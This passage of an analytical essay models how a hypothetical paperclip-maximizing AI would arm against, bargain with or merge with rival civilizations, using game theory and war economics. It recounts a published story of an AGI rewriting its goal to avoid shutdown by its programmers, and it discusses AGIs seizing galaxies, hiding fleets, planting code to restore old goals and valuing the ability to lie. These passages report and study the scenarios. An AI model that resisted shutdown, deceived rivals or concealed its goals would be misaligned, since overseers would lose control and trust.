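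Some readers who commented on Stone's essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, were less worried. Lukas doubts that self-replicating machines would end a galactic civilization, and expects that very capable AIs will have plenty of time to find solutions before people spread far between the stars. Another reader suggests that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could escape even a disaster that travels at light speed. They would need the expansion of space to stay out of reach, because light would otherwise catch anything slower. The same reader points out that in 100 to 150 billion years, this expansion will have cut off the Milky Way and its nearest neighbors from the rest of the universe.

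Undiscovered physics could shift the advantage toward either the attacker or the defender. Millidge assumes that wormholes, time travel and faster-than-light travel are impossible, and says that the outcome is unpredictable if any of them is possible. For example, a single probe carrying one end of a wormhole might let an entire army through, and the defender would no longer benefit from being close to its factories. A technologically mature civilization would already know whether this could happen. A maximizer that wasn't yet mature would need to find out, preferably before its rivals did.

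### What this means for vigilance

If defense has the advantage, a maximizer needs less vigilance, but still needs some. Its neighbors leave it alone because an attack would use more resources than they would gain. If it turned its defensive lasers into paperclips, attacking it would become worthwhile.

Much of this vigilance could be intermittent. Beams arrive without warning, so the only protection is something the defender does constantly, such as moving at random. RKVs from another galaxy take so long to arrive that most of the defense could lie idle until a sentry detected a launch. If sentries can detect RKVs only from a light-year away, the defense has at most 41 days to respond, and the machines nearby have to be ready.

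If attackers have the advantage, vigilance could be worth much more or much less. It is worth most where a slightly better sensor or an earlier shot decides who keeps a galaxy. Where nothing can stop an attack, watching for one is useless, and a maximizer would do better to strike first or make its paperclips while it can. Wars that attackers can win could also leave a single winner, which is what *Prediction* expects when AIs compete, and that winner would have no neighbors left to guard against.

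## How much would a maximizer spend on defense against a known rival?

Every laser a maximizer builds uses matter that could have been paperclips, but if it builds too few it may lose galaxies. Economists have modeled this choice for parties with no higher authority to protect what they own. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, calls this condition anarchy, in which each party has to take and hold resources by its own efforts. His examples include rival nations, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals. Two civilizations with neighboring galaxies would also fit the definition.

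### Arms against output

Suppose two equal sides each have resources R. Each puts f into arms and uses the remaining R − f for production. In the simplest model, both sides' output goes into a common pool, and their arms determine each side's share. A rival may have no use for paperclips, so the pool is best understood as matter and energy that either side could use.

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns each side's arms into its share of the pool. The most common one is

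side 1's share = f₁ᵏ / (f₁ᵏ + f₂ᵏ)

The exponent k, the *decisiveness* of the contest, measures how strongly a small advantage in arms raises a side's share. A side with twice its rival's arms gets 52 percent of the pool if k is 0.1, 67 percent if k is 1 and 89 percent if k is 3. The formula can also give a side's chance of winning the whole pool, which makes no difference to an agent that cares only about the expected number of paperclips.

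To find how much each side spends, start with both holding arms f, so that each gets half, and let side 1 consider adding 1 percent to its arms. That raises f₁ᵏ by about k percent, which raises side 1's share by about k/4 of a percentage point. (If k is 1, the share goes from 50 percent to 1.01/2.01, or 50.25 percent.) The pool contains 2(R − f), so side 1 gains

(k/400) × 2(R − f) = k(R − f)/200

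But the extra arms also take 0.01f out of production. Side 1 would have received half of that, so it loses f/200. If the gain is larger than the loss, it should add arms, and if the loss is larger, it should cut them. Neither side has a reason to change when the two are equal:

k(R − f) = f, so f/R = k/(1 + k)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, derive the same result with calculus. Each side spends half of what it has on arms if k is 1, and about 9 percent if k is 0.1. Both would be better off without arms, since each would still get half of a larger pool. But with this formula, if neither side had arms, either could take the whole pool with a single gun.

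The two sides can spend this much without fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that, in this model, sides that expect to divide the pool peacefully, according to their relative strength, arm as heavily as sides that expect a war.

Nobody knows what k would be in a war between galaxies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates from data even for conflicts on Earth. But Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough. Otherwise a small lead can bring one side large gains, which it can use to build more arms, until it has everything. Rivals that have faced each other for a billion years are therefore probably in a contest with low decisiveness, where the formula gives modest spending. This weakens the argument from rivals, because the rivals most likely to last also require the least spending on arms.

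### When most of the output is safe

Two civilizations millions of light-years apart probably wouldn't have everything they own at risk. Let c be the fraction of each side's output that the other could take. The formula below is a simple illustration, not a published result, and the values of c are examples, not estimates.

Adding 1 percent to its arms now gains side 1 a larger share of only the contested part, which is worth ck(R − f)/200. The loss is larger than before, because most of the output that side 1 gives up would have been securely its own. Of the 0.01f that it no longer produces, it would have kept all of the secure fraction, 1 − c, and half of the contested fraction, c. The loss is therefore

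0.01f × (1 − c/2) = f(2 − c)/200

Setting gain equal to loss gives

ck(R − f) = f(2 − c), so f/R = ck/(2 − c + ck)

If c is 1, this is the first formula again. The table shows the share of its resources that each side spends on arms.

| Decisiveness (k) | Everything contestable | A tenth contestable | A hundredth contestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.6% | 0.25% |
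| 0.1 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

When k is 1, the formula simplifies to c/2. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, get the same level of arms from a slightly different model, in which laws and institutions secure part of each side's income. Between galaxies, distance would have to provide that security. Skaperdas and Vaidya also report that the world's governments spent about 2.3 percent of global output on their armed forces in 2023. With k at 1, the formula gives that figure if a little under 5 percent of output is contestable. The comparison is loose, since countries have many neighbors and some of them are allies, but it suggests the numbers in the table aren't absurd.

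The second formula can fail when k is well above 1. With k at 3 and a tenth of output contestable, it gives spending of 14 percent, which would leave a side with 86 percent of R. A maximizer would do better to disarm, let the rival have the contested tenth and keep 90 percent than to keep matching its rival's arms.

### Guarding only the edge

Geometry gives one way to estimate c. Suppose a maximizer holds a sphere of radius r, and rivals can threaten only an outer shell of thickness δ. If the shell is thin, its volume is about its area times its thickness, 4πr²δ. Dividing by the volume of the whole sphere, 4πr³/3, gives

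share of the territory in the shell ≈ 3δ/r

In a territory 500 million light-years in radius, an outer shell 10 million light-years thick makes up about 6 percent of the volume. At the density of galaxies that the grabby model assumes, the territory would contain about a million galaxies, some 60,000 of them in the shell. Doubling the radius halves the shell's share, so a larger territory needs guards in a smaller proportion of its volume.

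If c is 0.06 and k is 1, arms take 3 percent of the whole territory's resources, equivalent to half of everything in the shell. The interior could contribute, but a call for help would take up to 500 million years to reach the center, and the help would take even longer to arrive. Most of the arms would therefore have to be near the edge long before anyone needed them.

The shell calculation fails if attacks can reach the interior. Beams can cross the whole territory, although distance weakens them. A beam fired from 500 million light-years away spreads over 40,000 times the area of one fired from Andromeda at the Milky Way, and the attacker has to aim with a picture that is 500 million years old. Hidden probes are worse, because one that slipped through the shell could copy itself in an unguarded galaxy. Millidge therefore thinks a defender needs weapons throughout its galaxy, along with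 sensors that can detect any appreciable gathering of matter or energy there. If such probes made everything contestable and k were 0.1, the formula would give spending of 9 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if only the shell were at risk.

### Might it spend nothing?

In the standard formula a side with no arms loses the whole contested pool to any armed rival, so spending never falls to zero. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two sides' arms rather than their ratio:

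side 1's share = 1 / (1 + e^(q(f₂ − f₁)))

Here q measures decisiveness. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, q is 0.04 and the two sides contest a prize worth 100 units. If neither is armed, the first unit of arms raises a side's share by about one percentage point, which is worth one unit, the same as the arms cost. Neither side gains by arming, so both can stay unarmed. In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 units on arms and gets 93 percent of the prize. The second spends nothing and keeps 7 percent, because a victor can't find and carry off everything.

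Hirshleifer expects this form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who become tired or distracted. War between galaxies would have enormous refuges and very old information, so a maximizer might need few arms or none. But the peace in the first example would not hold if the prize were worth 200 units and nothing else changed, because each side would then gain by arming.

An advantage for the defender also reduces spending. It is different from low decisiveness, which means that extra arms make little difference to either side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent it with a weight, here called θ, which is the defender's chance of winning when both sides have equal arms. If they contest a fixed prize, such as one border galaxy, each side spends

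kθ(1 − θ) × the value of the prize

With k at 1, each side spends 25 percent of the galaxy's value in an even contest, but only about 1 percent if θ is 0.99. The attacker spends less because more arms would hardly improve its chances, and the defender spends less because it is nearly certain to win anyway. If war between galaxies favors the defender as strongly as Millidge believes, the 1 percent figure is probably a better guide than the even contests in the table. Millidge gives no percentage, but expects a well-prepared civilization to survive a bombardment by diverting a "relatively small fraction" of its resources.

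### Unequal sides and more than one neighbor

When everything is contestable, a poorer side can catch up completely with a richer one. Suppose one side has 140 units of resources, the other has 60, and k is 1. Under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula, each spends 50 units on arms, half the average of their resources. That is 83 percent of what the poorer side has and 36 percent of what the richer has. They then split the output equally. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. It arises because the poorer side has less output of its own to lose and more of its rival's to gain.

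The paradox weakens when the gap is very large. If one side has a thousand times the other's resources, the poorer side puts everything into arms, and the richer side needs to put in only about 3 percent of its resources to keep 97 percent of the output. A maximizer with a million galaxies could therefore guard against a one-galaxy neighbor with a small share of its resources, though the neighbor might have to put everything into war.

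More rivals usually mean more arms. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, analyzes a version in which n equal agents all fight over a common pool. The share that each spends on arms works out at

k(n − 1) / (1 + k(n − 1))

With k at 0.1, two rivals spend 9 percent each, but eleven spend half.

Spending also depends on which rivals can reach each other. In *Warlord Competition*, Skaperdas compares warlords who can attack only their immediate neighbors with warlords who can all attack one another. When only neighbors fight, soldiers use up half of what the warlords are fighting over, however many warlords there are. When anyone can attack anyone, ten warlords use up 90 percent of it. Civilizations that meet only at their borders resemble the first group, but they would be more like the second if beams or hidden probes could reach everyone. Longer-range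 weapons could therefore raise spending even if they made no single war more decisive.

### Arms races and secrets

The formulas assume that both sides choose once, at the same time, with full knowledge of each other's resources. Real rivals build up their arms over time. If two border galaxies are 10 million light-years apart, each sees the arms that the other had 10 million years ago. Either side might build extra weapons to match ones it wrongly assumes the other has built since then, and the other might respond to those weapons before the first side learns of its mistake.

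On the other hand, many arms last a long time. Once a maximizer has built a mirror, it only needs to make repairs, so spending could be high during the buildup and low for the next billion years. If the threat ever ended, the maximizer could also turn the mirror into paperclips, so building it would only have delayed those paperclips. The energy used by the lasers, however, could not be recovered.

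Under the standard formula, secrecy can lower spending, even though a cautious side might be expected to prepare for the worst. Millidge recommends keeping part of one's industry cold and on obscure orbits, which would make it very hard for a rival to count. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units, k is 1, and a maximizer knows that its rival has 25 units of arms. Its best reply is also 25. If the rival is instead equally likely to have 5 units or 45, the average is still 25, but the best reply falls to about 19, because a weak rival takes fewer arms to beat and each extra weapon achieves less against a strong one.

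But secrecy makes information more valuable. If the maximizer in this example could find out which rival it faced, it would spend 17 units against the weak one and 22 against the strong one. It might therefore move some of its budget from weapons to telescopes and to analyzing their data.

### How much of the spending is thinking?

A maximizer could spend heavily on defense without devoting much of it to thought. Lasers need mirrors and power supplies, habitats need fuel to dodge, and minefields need dust. The dust screen described earlier, which would surround a galaxy and do no thinking, would weigh about a hundred trillion times as much as all the sentries combined if there were a billion-ton sentry at every star. The machines that direct the weapons could be a tiny part of the total, and a maximizer would have good reason to keep them as small as the job allowed.

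But a tiny part of a galaxy is still a lot. Suppose a maximizer spends 0.5 percent of a galaxy's power on arms, as in the table when a hundredth of its output is contestable and k is 1. Suppose also that only a thousandth of that goes to computing. A galaxy like ours gives off about 10³⁷ watts, so the computers would get

10³⁷ × 0.005 × 0.001 = 5 × 10³¹ watts

That much power would run 2.5 × 10³⁰ machines at 20 watts each, the power a human brain uses. That is about 300 billion billion machines for every person alive today, using one part in 200,000 of the galaxy's power. The thousandth is a guess, but even a billionth would run hundreds of trillions of machines for every living person. These figures measure the power available for computing. How much thinking it would support depends on the machines and what they had to do.

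The energy might also reduce the maximizer's paperclip total by less than its share of the budget suggests. Steel paperclips are mostly iron, and most ordinary matter is hydrogen. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases about 0.9 percent of its mass as energy. A maximizer that had to do this anyway could run computers on that energy, and it might give up little besides the matter in the computers. It would have to leave some hydrogen unfused for as long as the guards needed power, but that would only delay the paperclips made from it.

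## Would rivals fight or reach a settlement?

When two rivals arm against each other, both end up with less than if neither had armed, and a war would destroy still more. If they could trust each other, they could divide the disputed galaxies and turn most of their weapons into paperclips. How vigilant each must remain therefore depends on whether they can make a lasting agreement.

### Why a war needs explaining

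Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys things both sides value, both would be better off agreeing beforehand on whatever division of territory it would produce. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a bargain they both preferred, not only that each expected to gain more than it lost.

Suppose A and B dispute some territory and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability p. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both measured as shares of the territory's value. A can then expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. If A's share in a peaceful division is x, both sides prefer peace when

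p − a < x < p + b

The range has a width of a + b, so some division is better for both as long as war costs them anything.

Two equal maximizers each have an even chance of winning a war, so p is 0.5. If each would lose the equivalent of 30 percent of the territory's value by fighting, each can expect 50 − 30 = 20 percent from a war. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives A between 20 and 80 percent to war. An even split would give each two and a half times what it could expect from fighting.

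Fearon's result requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer meets that condition, because 50 guaranteed galaxies and a 50% chance of getting 100 give the same expected number of paperclips.

If each of these maximizers held half the territory, neither would gain by attacking, and they would have no border to negotiate. Disputes arise when the existing division doesn't match the balance of power. If A held half but had a 90 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 60 percent of the territory to A, so it would demand at least that much. B would do better to give way, because it would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. A bargain that avoids war can therefore be very bad for the weaker side.

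### What could still cause a war

Fearon considers three reasons rational sides might fail to reach such a bargain: they may be fighting over something they can't divide, have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or be unable to commit to a deal.

Indivisible goods should cause little conflict between agents that want only matter and energy, since they can divide both as finely as they like. Even rivals who wanted a single object could draw lots for it, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a lottery with the same odds as a war is better for both sides because it destroys nothing. But the loser of the lottery might fight anyway, so the real obstacle to a settlement is that the rivals can't commit to accepting the result.

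Private information is a more serious problem. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would do B damage equal to 30 percent of the territory's value or only 10 percent. With an even chance of winning, B would hold out for 20 percent of the territory in the first case and 40 percent in the second. If A can make only one offer, B will accept 40 percent in either case, leaving A with 60 percent. But if A is 80 percent sure that war would do B the greater damage, it can do better on average by offering just over 20 percent. It then has an 80 percent chance of keeping almost 80 percent of the territory and a 20 percent chance of a war worth 20 percent to it, for an average of about 68 percent. A would accept a one-in-five risk of war even though it knows that a peaceful bargain exists. B can't remove the risk by announcing that war would do it little damage, because it would have reason to say that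 either way.

Proving one's strength to a rival can also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more about Russia's forces in the Far East than Russia knew about Japan's. Fearon argues that the Japanese couldn't use this advantage to win concessions, because the Russians wouldn't have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Two technologically mature AIs could still have secret fleets, even though they would have no secret inventions.

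In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks which of these problems would remain between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. An AGI might be able to prove its claims without revealing its secrets. Each side could make a copy of itself, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the information needed for a bargain. Clifton adds that this may not work between complex civilizations in the far future. Finding out how willing a civilization was to fight might require a lot of computation to simulate what it would do in many situations, and its rival might be unable to check that it had disclosed everything.

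Even perfect information wouldn't guarantee peace. Powell notes that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. He also cites long civil wars, in which each side should soon learn how strong the other is. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Their length suggests that the sides couldn't trust each other to keep an agreement.

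The clearest case is a shift of power. A declining side may attack now because it expects its rival to demand better terms later, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. The rival would like to promise restraint, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. In Powell's model, d is the share of everything that a war would destroy, p is the rising side's present chance of winning and Δ is how much that chance will increase before the next round of bargaining. If the declining side is very patient, it compares

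- fighting now: (1 − p)(1 − d)
- waiting: 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

Fighting is better than settling when Δ, the rise in the rival's chance of winning, is greater than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of everything that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 10 percent, a rise of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. In the example of two equal maximizers, a war would destroy 60 percent, so no rise could be large enough to cause one.

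A large advantage from striking first, as in the games behind the dark forest, can also make every peaceful division unstable. In Fearon's version, this happens when attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than a + b, which is 60 percentage points for the two equal maximizers. An advantage for the defender widens the range of stable bargains, so this danger is small if Millidge is right that war between galaxies favors the defender.

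Powell notes that a long armed peace can be worse than a war. Suppose two equal sides would each have to spend 9 percent of their output on arms forever, while a war would destroy 5 percent of everything and leave the winner with nobody to guard against. Each side would expect 45.5 percent of the total from peace and 47.5 percent from war. An agreement to disarm would give each side 50 percent, if they could rely on it.

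### Programs that read each other

Two maximizers that have promised to disarm face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the other does, each gains by secretly keeping its weapons, but both are better off if both disarm than if neither does. In the ordinary version of this game, two rational players break their promises.

The result can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code before acting. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. When two CliqueBots play, neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other would then defect. But as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, programs with the same strategy but slightly different code would defect against each other. An AI from Earth and one from another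 galaxy would be very unlikely to have identical code.

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. The explanation uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true," then it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate." If there were a proof of S, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, which would make S true. The programs can prove this from each other's code, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove S, and they cooperate.

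A maximizer might prefer another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against a program that would cooperate with anyone.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs for such games that analyzed an opponent's code and adapted to it. Real rivals, though, would probably each see only part of the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives each program probabilities for what its opponent might be, in place of the opponent's actual code. In its experiments, more transparency made more cooperation stable, and also increased cooperation in a model where successful strategies spread through a population.

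When a rival's code is too hard to interpret, a program could run it to see what it does. If each program did this, the simulations would nest forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying what it does. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain ends after an average of 20 runs. But with three players, every run that doesn't stop simulates two others, so each run starts 1.9 more on average and the number of runs grows exponentially. In this simple form, the method wouldn't work for a maximizer with several neighbors.

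### A joint successor

Two AIs could also stop being rivals by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with missed opportunities. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to get managers and staff to serve the company's aims. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to serve them both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* similarly argues that AIs could cooperate far more easily than humans by combining their goals into one.

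The usual proposal is a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of both goals. If one side wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks, the successor would maximize

w × (number of paperclips) + (1 − w) × (number of thumbtacks)

where the weight w reflects each side's bargaining power. Taken literally, this can fail. Suppose a paperclip takes one gram of steel, a thumbtack takes two, and w is a half. Each gram then produces twice as much value as paperclips, so the successor would never make a thumbtack, and the thumbtack maximizer wouldn't agree to build it. If w is one third, a gram is worth the same either way, and the successor has no reason to prefer one split to another. The founders would therefore do better to fix each product's share of the matter, or to draw lots for the successor's goal before switching it on. To a maximizer, an even chance of everything is worth as much as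 a certain half.

A critic of such mergers objects that agents can fake any source code, and that the more advanced two agents are, the less either can trust what the other shows it. Supporters answer that neither side has to trust the other's code, because the two could agree on a design for a successor, build it at a site both can watch, gradually hand over their resources to it and then shut themselves down. They could also program the successor to side with whichever of them kept the bargain, so neither would lose by going first.

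This deals with fake code but not hidden property. A maximizer could hand over everything its rival knew about and keep a fleet hidden between galaxies. The fleet would have to defeat a successor with nearly all the resources of both founders. If defense has a large advantage, keeping the fleet would be pointless. But if a few hidden probes could multiply and take a galaxy, the successor would have to keep looking for them.

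The power to make binding commitments can also cause a war. If each of the two equal maximizers binds itself, before hearing from the other, to accept no less than 60 percent, they will fight, although both would have preferred an even split. Clifton thinks that better disclosure and stronger commitments wouldn't remove this danger, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. One remedy is for both sides to accept a second bargaining procedure in principle beforehand, and follow it if their demands turn out to be incompatible.

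### Can a deal survive the distance?

If two border galaxies are 10 million light-years apart, an offer and its reply take 20 million years. Envoys could shorten the talks by meeting in one place. A maximizer has the same goal everywhere, so its envoy could judge an offer much as the rest of it would, though the envoy's information would be old.

Carrying out the deal would take much longer. In a territory 500 million light-years in radius, the order to hand control to a joint successor would take 500 million years to travel from the border to the center. Light from the far side would take a billion years to reach the neighbor and show whether regions there had obeyed. But distant regions of a maximizer would be unlikely to change goals in the meantime. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI will make it possible to preserve even very detailed goals far into the future without losing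 any information.

Power could shift while messages were in transit. Suppose two maximizers each hold a territory 400 million light-years in radius. One is hemmed in, but the other can still expand at half the speed of light. During one 20-million-year exchange, the expanding maximizer's territory grows by 10 million light-years in radius and 7.7 percent in volume. If arms are proportional to volume and decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51.9 percent. By Powell's formula, that shift would lead to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 2 percent of what the two sides had.

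So light lag alone probably wouldn't ruin a deal between large, mature neighbors. The danger is greater when one side is still young and growing fast, since its strength could multiply before it got a reply to its first message. A rising side can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

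Giving up territory is risky because it can strengthen the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. According to Fearon, this problem causes war only when even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the balance of power. Maximizers with a million galaxies each could trade one galaxy at a time, which would change the balance very little.

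### Changing one's own goal

A maximizer might also make itself trustworthy by changing its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses this possibility to challenge the idea that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. It opens with a story about an AGI that wants only paperclips. Because its programmers might switch it off, the AGI rewrites its goal to give their wishes equal weight, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if it were shut down.

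The AGI then takes over nearby galaxies and meets a few alien superintelligences, which form coalitions and fight one another. As each member of a coalition grows smarter, its partners expect it to find better ways of betraying them. So each uses much of its new wealth to work out how to change its goal so that others will trust it, whether or not they should. Later the AGI meets thousands of equals. Competition pushes them all to the edge of survival, and their goals become almost the same. Paperclips are now only a small part of what the AGI wants, though it still makes an enormous number of them.

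This story is one of the best illustrations of how rivals could keep a maximizer thinking, because when one side becomes more intelligent, the others have more to think about.

The reason for changing a goal is the same problem of commitment. Suppose the AGI promises to pay a neighbor for disarming. Once the neighbor has disarmed, the AGI gets more paperclips by keeping the payment, so the neighbor refuses. If the AGI first rewrites its goal so that it dislikes breaking a promise more than it dislikes paying, and the neighbor can see this, the deal goes through. Miller and colleagues give three conditions:

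- The AGI expects the change to produce more of what it wanted before the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its goal.

An AGI far stronger than everyone around it would not meet the second condition, so it would keep its goal. A spread-out maximizer would probably meet the third condition, because its code would have to be stored in many places and it would have trouble coordinating across light-years to hide its goal.

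Being readable has disadvantages. In an example from the paper, an AGI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it can't tell which it faces, it will only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that's true, so if it stays silent, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak. If the castle is worth 100 and a raid does 10 in damage, the AGI that can't lie loses 50 on average and one that can lie loses 10. Some maximizers would therefore rather stay hard to read.

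A series of sensible changes can also leave an AGI working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that allies with a thumbtack maximizer, each giving half its weight to the other's product. A stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then demands that both adopt its goal. They agree because the three together can make so many more thumbtacks that the deal is a gain even by their mixed goals, and the former paperclip maximizer ends up opposed to paperclips. It could have prevented this by ruling out, from the start, any later change that was bad for its original goal. A thumbtack maximizer would have less trust in a partner that could easily drop its new liking for thumbtacks, and it would worry that the partner had hidden a program to restore its old goal. In the opening story, the AGI searches itself for such a program because its earlier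 self might have planted one and erased the memory.

The most extreme outcome, in which AGIs give up nearly everything they originally wanted, requires harsher conditions. Many AGIs with the same technology must compete for resources they need to survive. Being slightly less competitive than one's neighbors must be fatal, and the AGIs must fail to agree on limits to the competition. A draft of the paper said that an AGI under such conditions will abandon almost its entire goal. The published version is more cautious and adds that convergence on one goal might not happen.

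Neighbors that hold a million galaxies each would probably have the same technology, and a slight disadvantage wouldn't destroy either one if defense is much easier than attack. They might give some weight to each other's goals in return for peace, but would have little reason to give up their own.

### Deals without any contact

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that agents could cooperate even if they could never exchange a signal, an idea known as *acausal trade*. Suppose a paperclip maximizer with plenty of carbon works out that a diamond maximizer with plenty of iron probably exists beyond the cosmological event horizon, the distance past which nothing sent now can ever arrive. Each might make some of the other's product because it expects the other to reason the same way and do the same, even though neither would ever see what it got in return.

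The argument comes from a line of reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma that dates back to the 1960s. If two players are equally rational and know it, they should reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Each can then reason that if it cooperates, so will the other. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. Barasz and colleagues describe his view that similar minds are enough for it as controversial, to say the least. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that most of the philosophical debate concerns exact copies, and that philosophers have discussed merely similar agents only informally. A diamond maximizer in another part of the universe would be much less like the paperclip maximizer than a copy would.

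If such deals are possible, threats might be too. When Greenblatt put the chance of a defensive advantage at about 80 percent, another participant in the discussion objected that distance gives little protection against acausal conflict. An agent could resolve to make things a distant rival hates unless the rival complies. A rival able to predict this might give in, and lasers or minefields would not protect it. Greenblatt replied that his estimate covered only combat in space.

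An agent might protect itself by never giving in to threats of this kind, because anyone who predicted this would gain nothing by threatening it. Miller and colleagues recommend the same policy against ordinary blackmail. The policy would take some thought to adopt but very little to maintain. Acausal trade could take much more thought, because a maximizer would have to estimate which distant agents exist, what they want and how they reason. But it can't observe them, so its estimates would change only when it learned something new about the universe or had a new idea. Once it stopped making discoveries and having new ideas, it would have little left to work out.

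### After the agreement

Negotiating a settlement could take an immense amount of thought. If a maximizer used 1 percent of a large galaxy's power to negotiate for a million years, it could run about 5 × 10³³ machines at 20 watts each. This would take only a hundred-millionth of the energy the galaxy would give off in a trillion years at the same rate. After they settled, the two sides would mainly have to check that each was keeping the agreement.

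On one view, this checking would need intelligence for as long as the agreement lasted, because a treaty partner is still a capable agent with its own goal and would gain by finding an unforeseen loophole. If Clifton is right that some civilizations can be understood only by simulating them, a maximizer might have to keep running elaborate simulations of its neighbor. The coalitions in Miller and colleagues' story never reach a point where they can stop.

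On the opposing view, a verified merger would end the need for monitoring, because no partner would be left to cheat. Forethought argues that institutions run by AGI could, with enough investment, faithfully pursue a fixed goal until something outside stopped them. If the merged civilization were run this way, it would have no more reason to spy on its own regions than a single maximizer has. It would still have to search for hidden fleets and guard against agents that hadn't joined, but each further merger would leave fewer of those agents.

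Monitoring also uses up resources that a merger would save. The more thinking it took to watch a treaty partner, the more both sides would gain by replacing themselves with a single successor. Rivals that have made peace are therefore most likely to keep watching each other where they can't verify a merger, for example because neither can tell what the other has hidden.

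## What thinking does defense require, and could simple machinery do it?

Neighbors that can't verify a merger have to guard against each other for as long as both exist. A maximizer in this position has to keep its defenses running, but it has to keep thinking only if stopping a rival takes flexible thought and simpler machinery couldn't do the job as well. A guard has to watch, tell threats from harmless objects, act before help can arrive, predict what a rival will do, and prepare for weapons that nobody has built yet. Some of these tasks take much more thought than others.

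### Watching, and knowing what to shoot

Watching takes the least thought. Millidge describes a network of telescopes and radar stations around a galaxy that would track every object above a certain size, pick out any with an odd speed, path or spectrum, and check a random sample of the smaller ones. This work continues as long as an attacker might come, but it consists of measuring objects and comparing the results with a list.

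Telling threats from noise looks harder, because threats are so rare. If the mesh checks a trillion objects a year and its test wrongly flags one in a billion, it raises 1,000 false alarms a year. If an enemy probe comes once every million years, only one alarm in a billion is genuine. A second, equally accurate test that failed for unrelated reasons would cut the false alarms to about one every million years, so about half of the remaining alarms would be genuine.

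Usually the guard could skip the second test and push aside everything it flagged, because a laser pulse uses a negligible share of a galaxy's energy and deflecting a harmless rock does no damage. Judgment matters when a mistaken shot would do serious harm, mostly when the object belongs to somebody. The guard might mistake a neighbor's envoy for a weapon, or its weapons for ordinary industry. Millidge points out that a laser able to burn planets in another galaxy is much the same as the equipment a civilization would use to send power between its own stars. A machine with orders to attack any neighbor that built large lasers would therefore start wars over power equipment. Avoiding this requires working out what the neighbor intends, and continuing to do so for as long as the neighbor can change its plans.

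Attackers would also design their craft to fool the tests. Millidge expects decoys, jamming, and projectiles that split up near the target and weave as they approach. He thinks a defender would have to try out its systems extensively against such tricks. The defender could do most of that before any attack.

### Acting before help arrives

Nobody at the center of a large territory can run its defense. If a sentry spots a projectile one light-year away, moving at 90 percent of light speed, the projectile will hit 41 days later. A headquarters more than about 20 light-days away couldn't get an answer back in time. Most stars are several light-years from their nearest neighbor, so every star worth defending would need something there that could decide how to respond.

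Defenders of the argument from rivals expect minds everywhere mainly because each region would have to defend itself. They compare the maximizer to high-speed trading firms, which pay to keep their computers next to a stock exchange's because information loses value on the way. They also imagine tiny hostile machines that spread quietly through space and attack together on a signal, leaving no time for help to arrive from elsewhere. Dangers differ from place to place, and a mind that specialized in its own surroundings could handle them with less machinery than one that was ready for everything. News would also reach these minds at different times, so two of them might disagree about whether a war had started. The defenders conclude that there would be a great many distinct individuals that all wanted paperclips.

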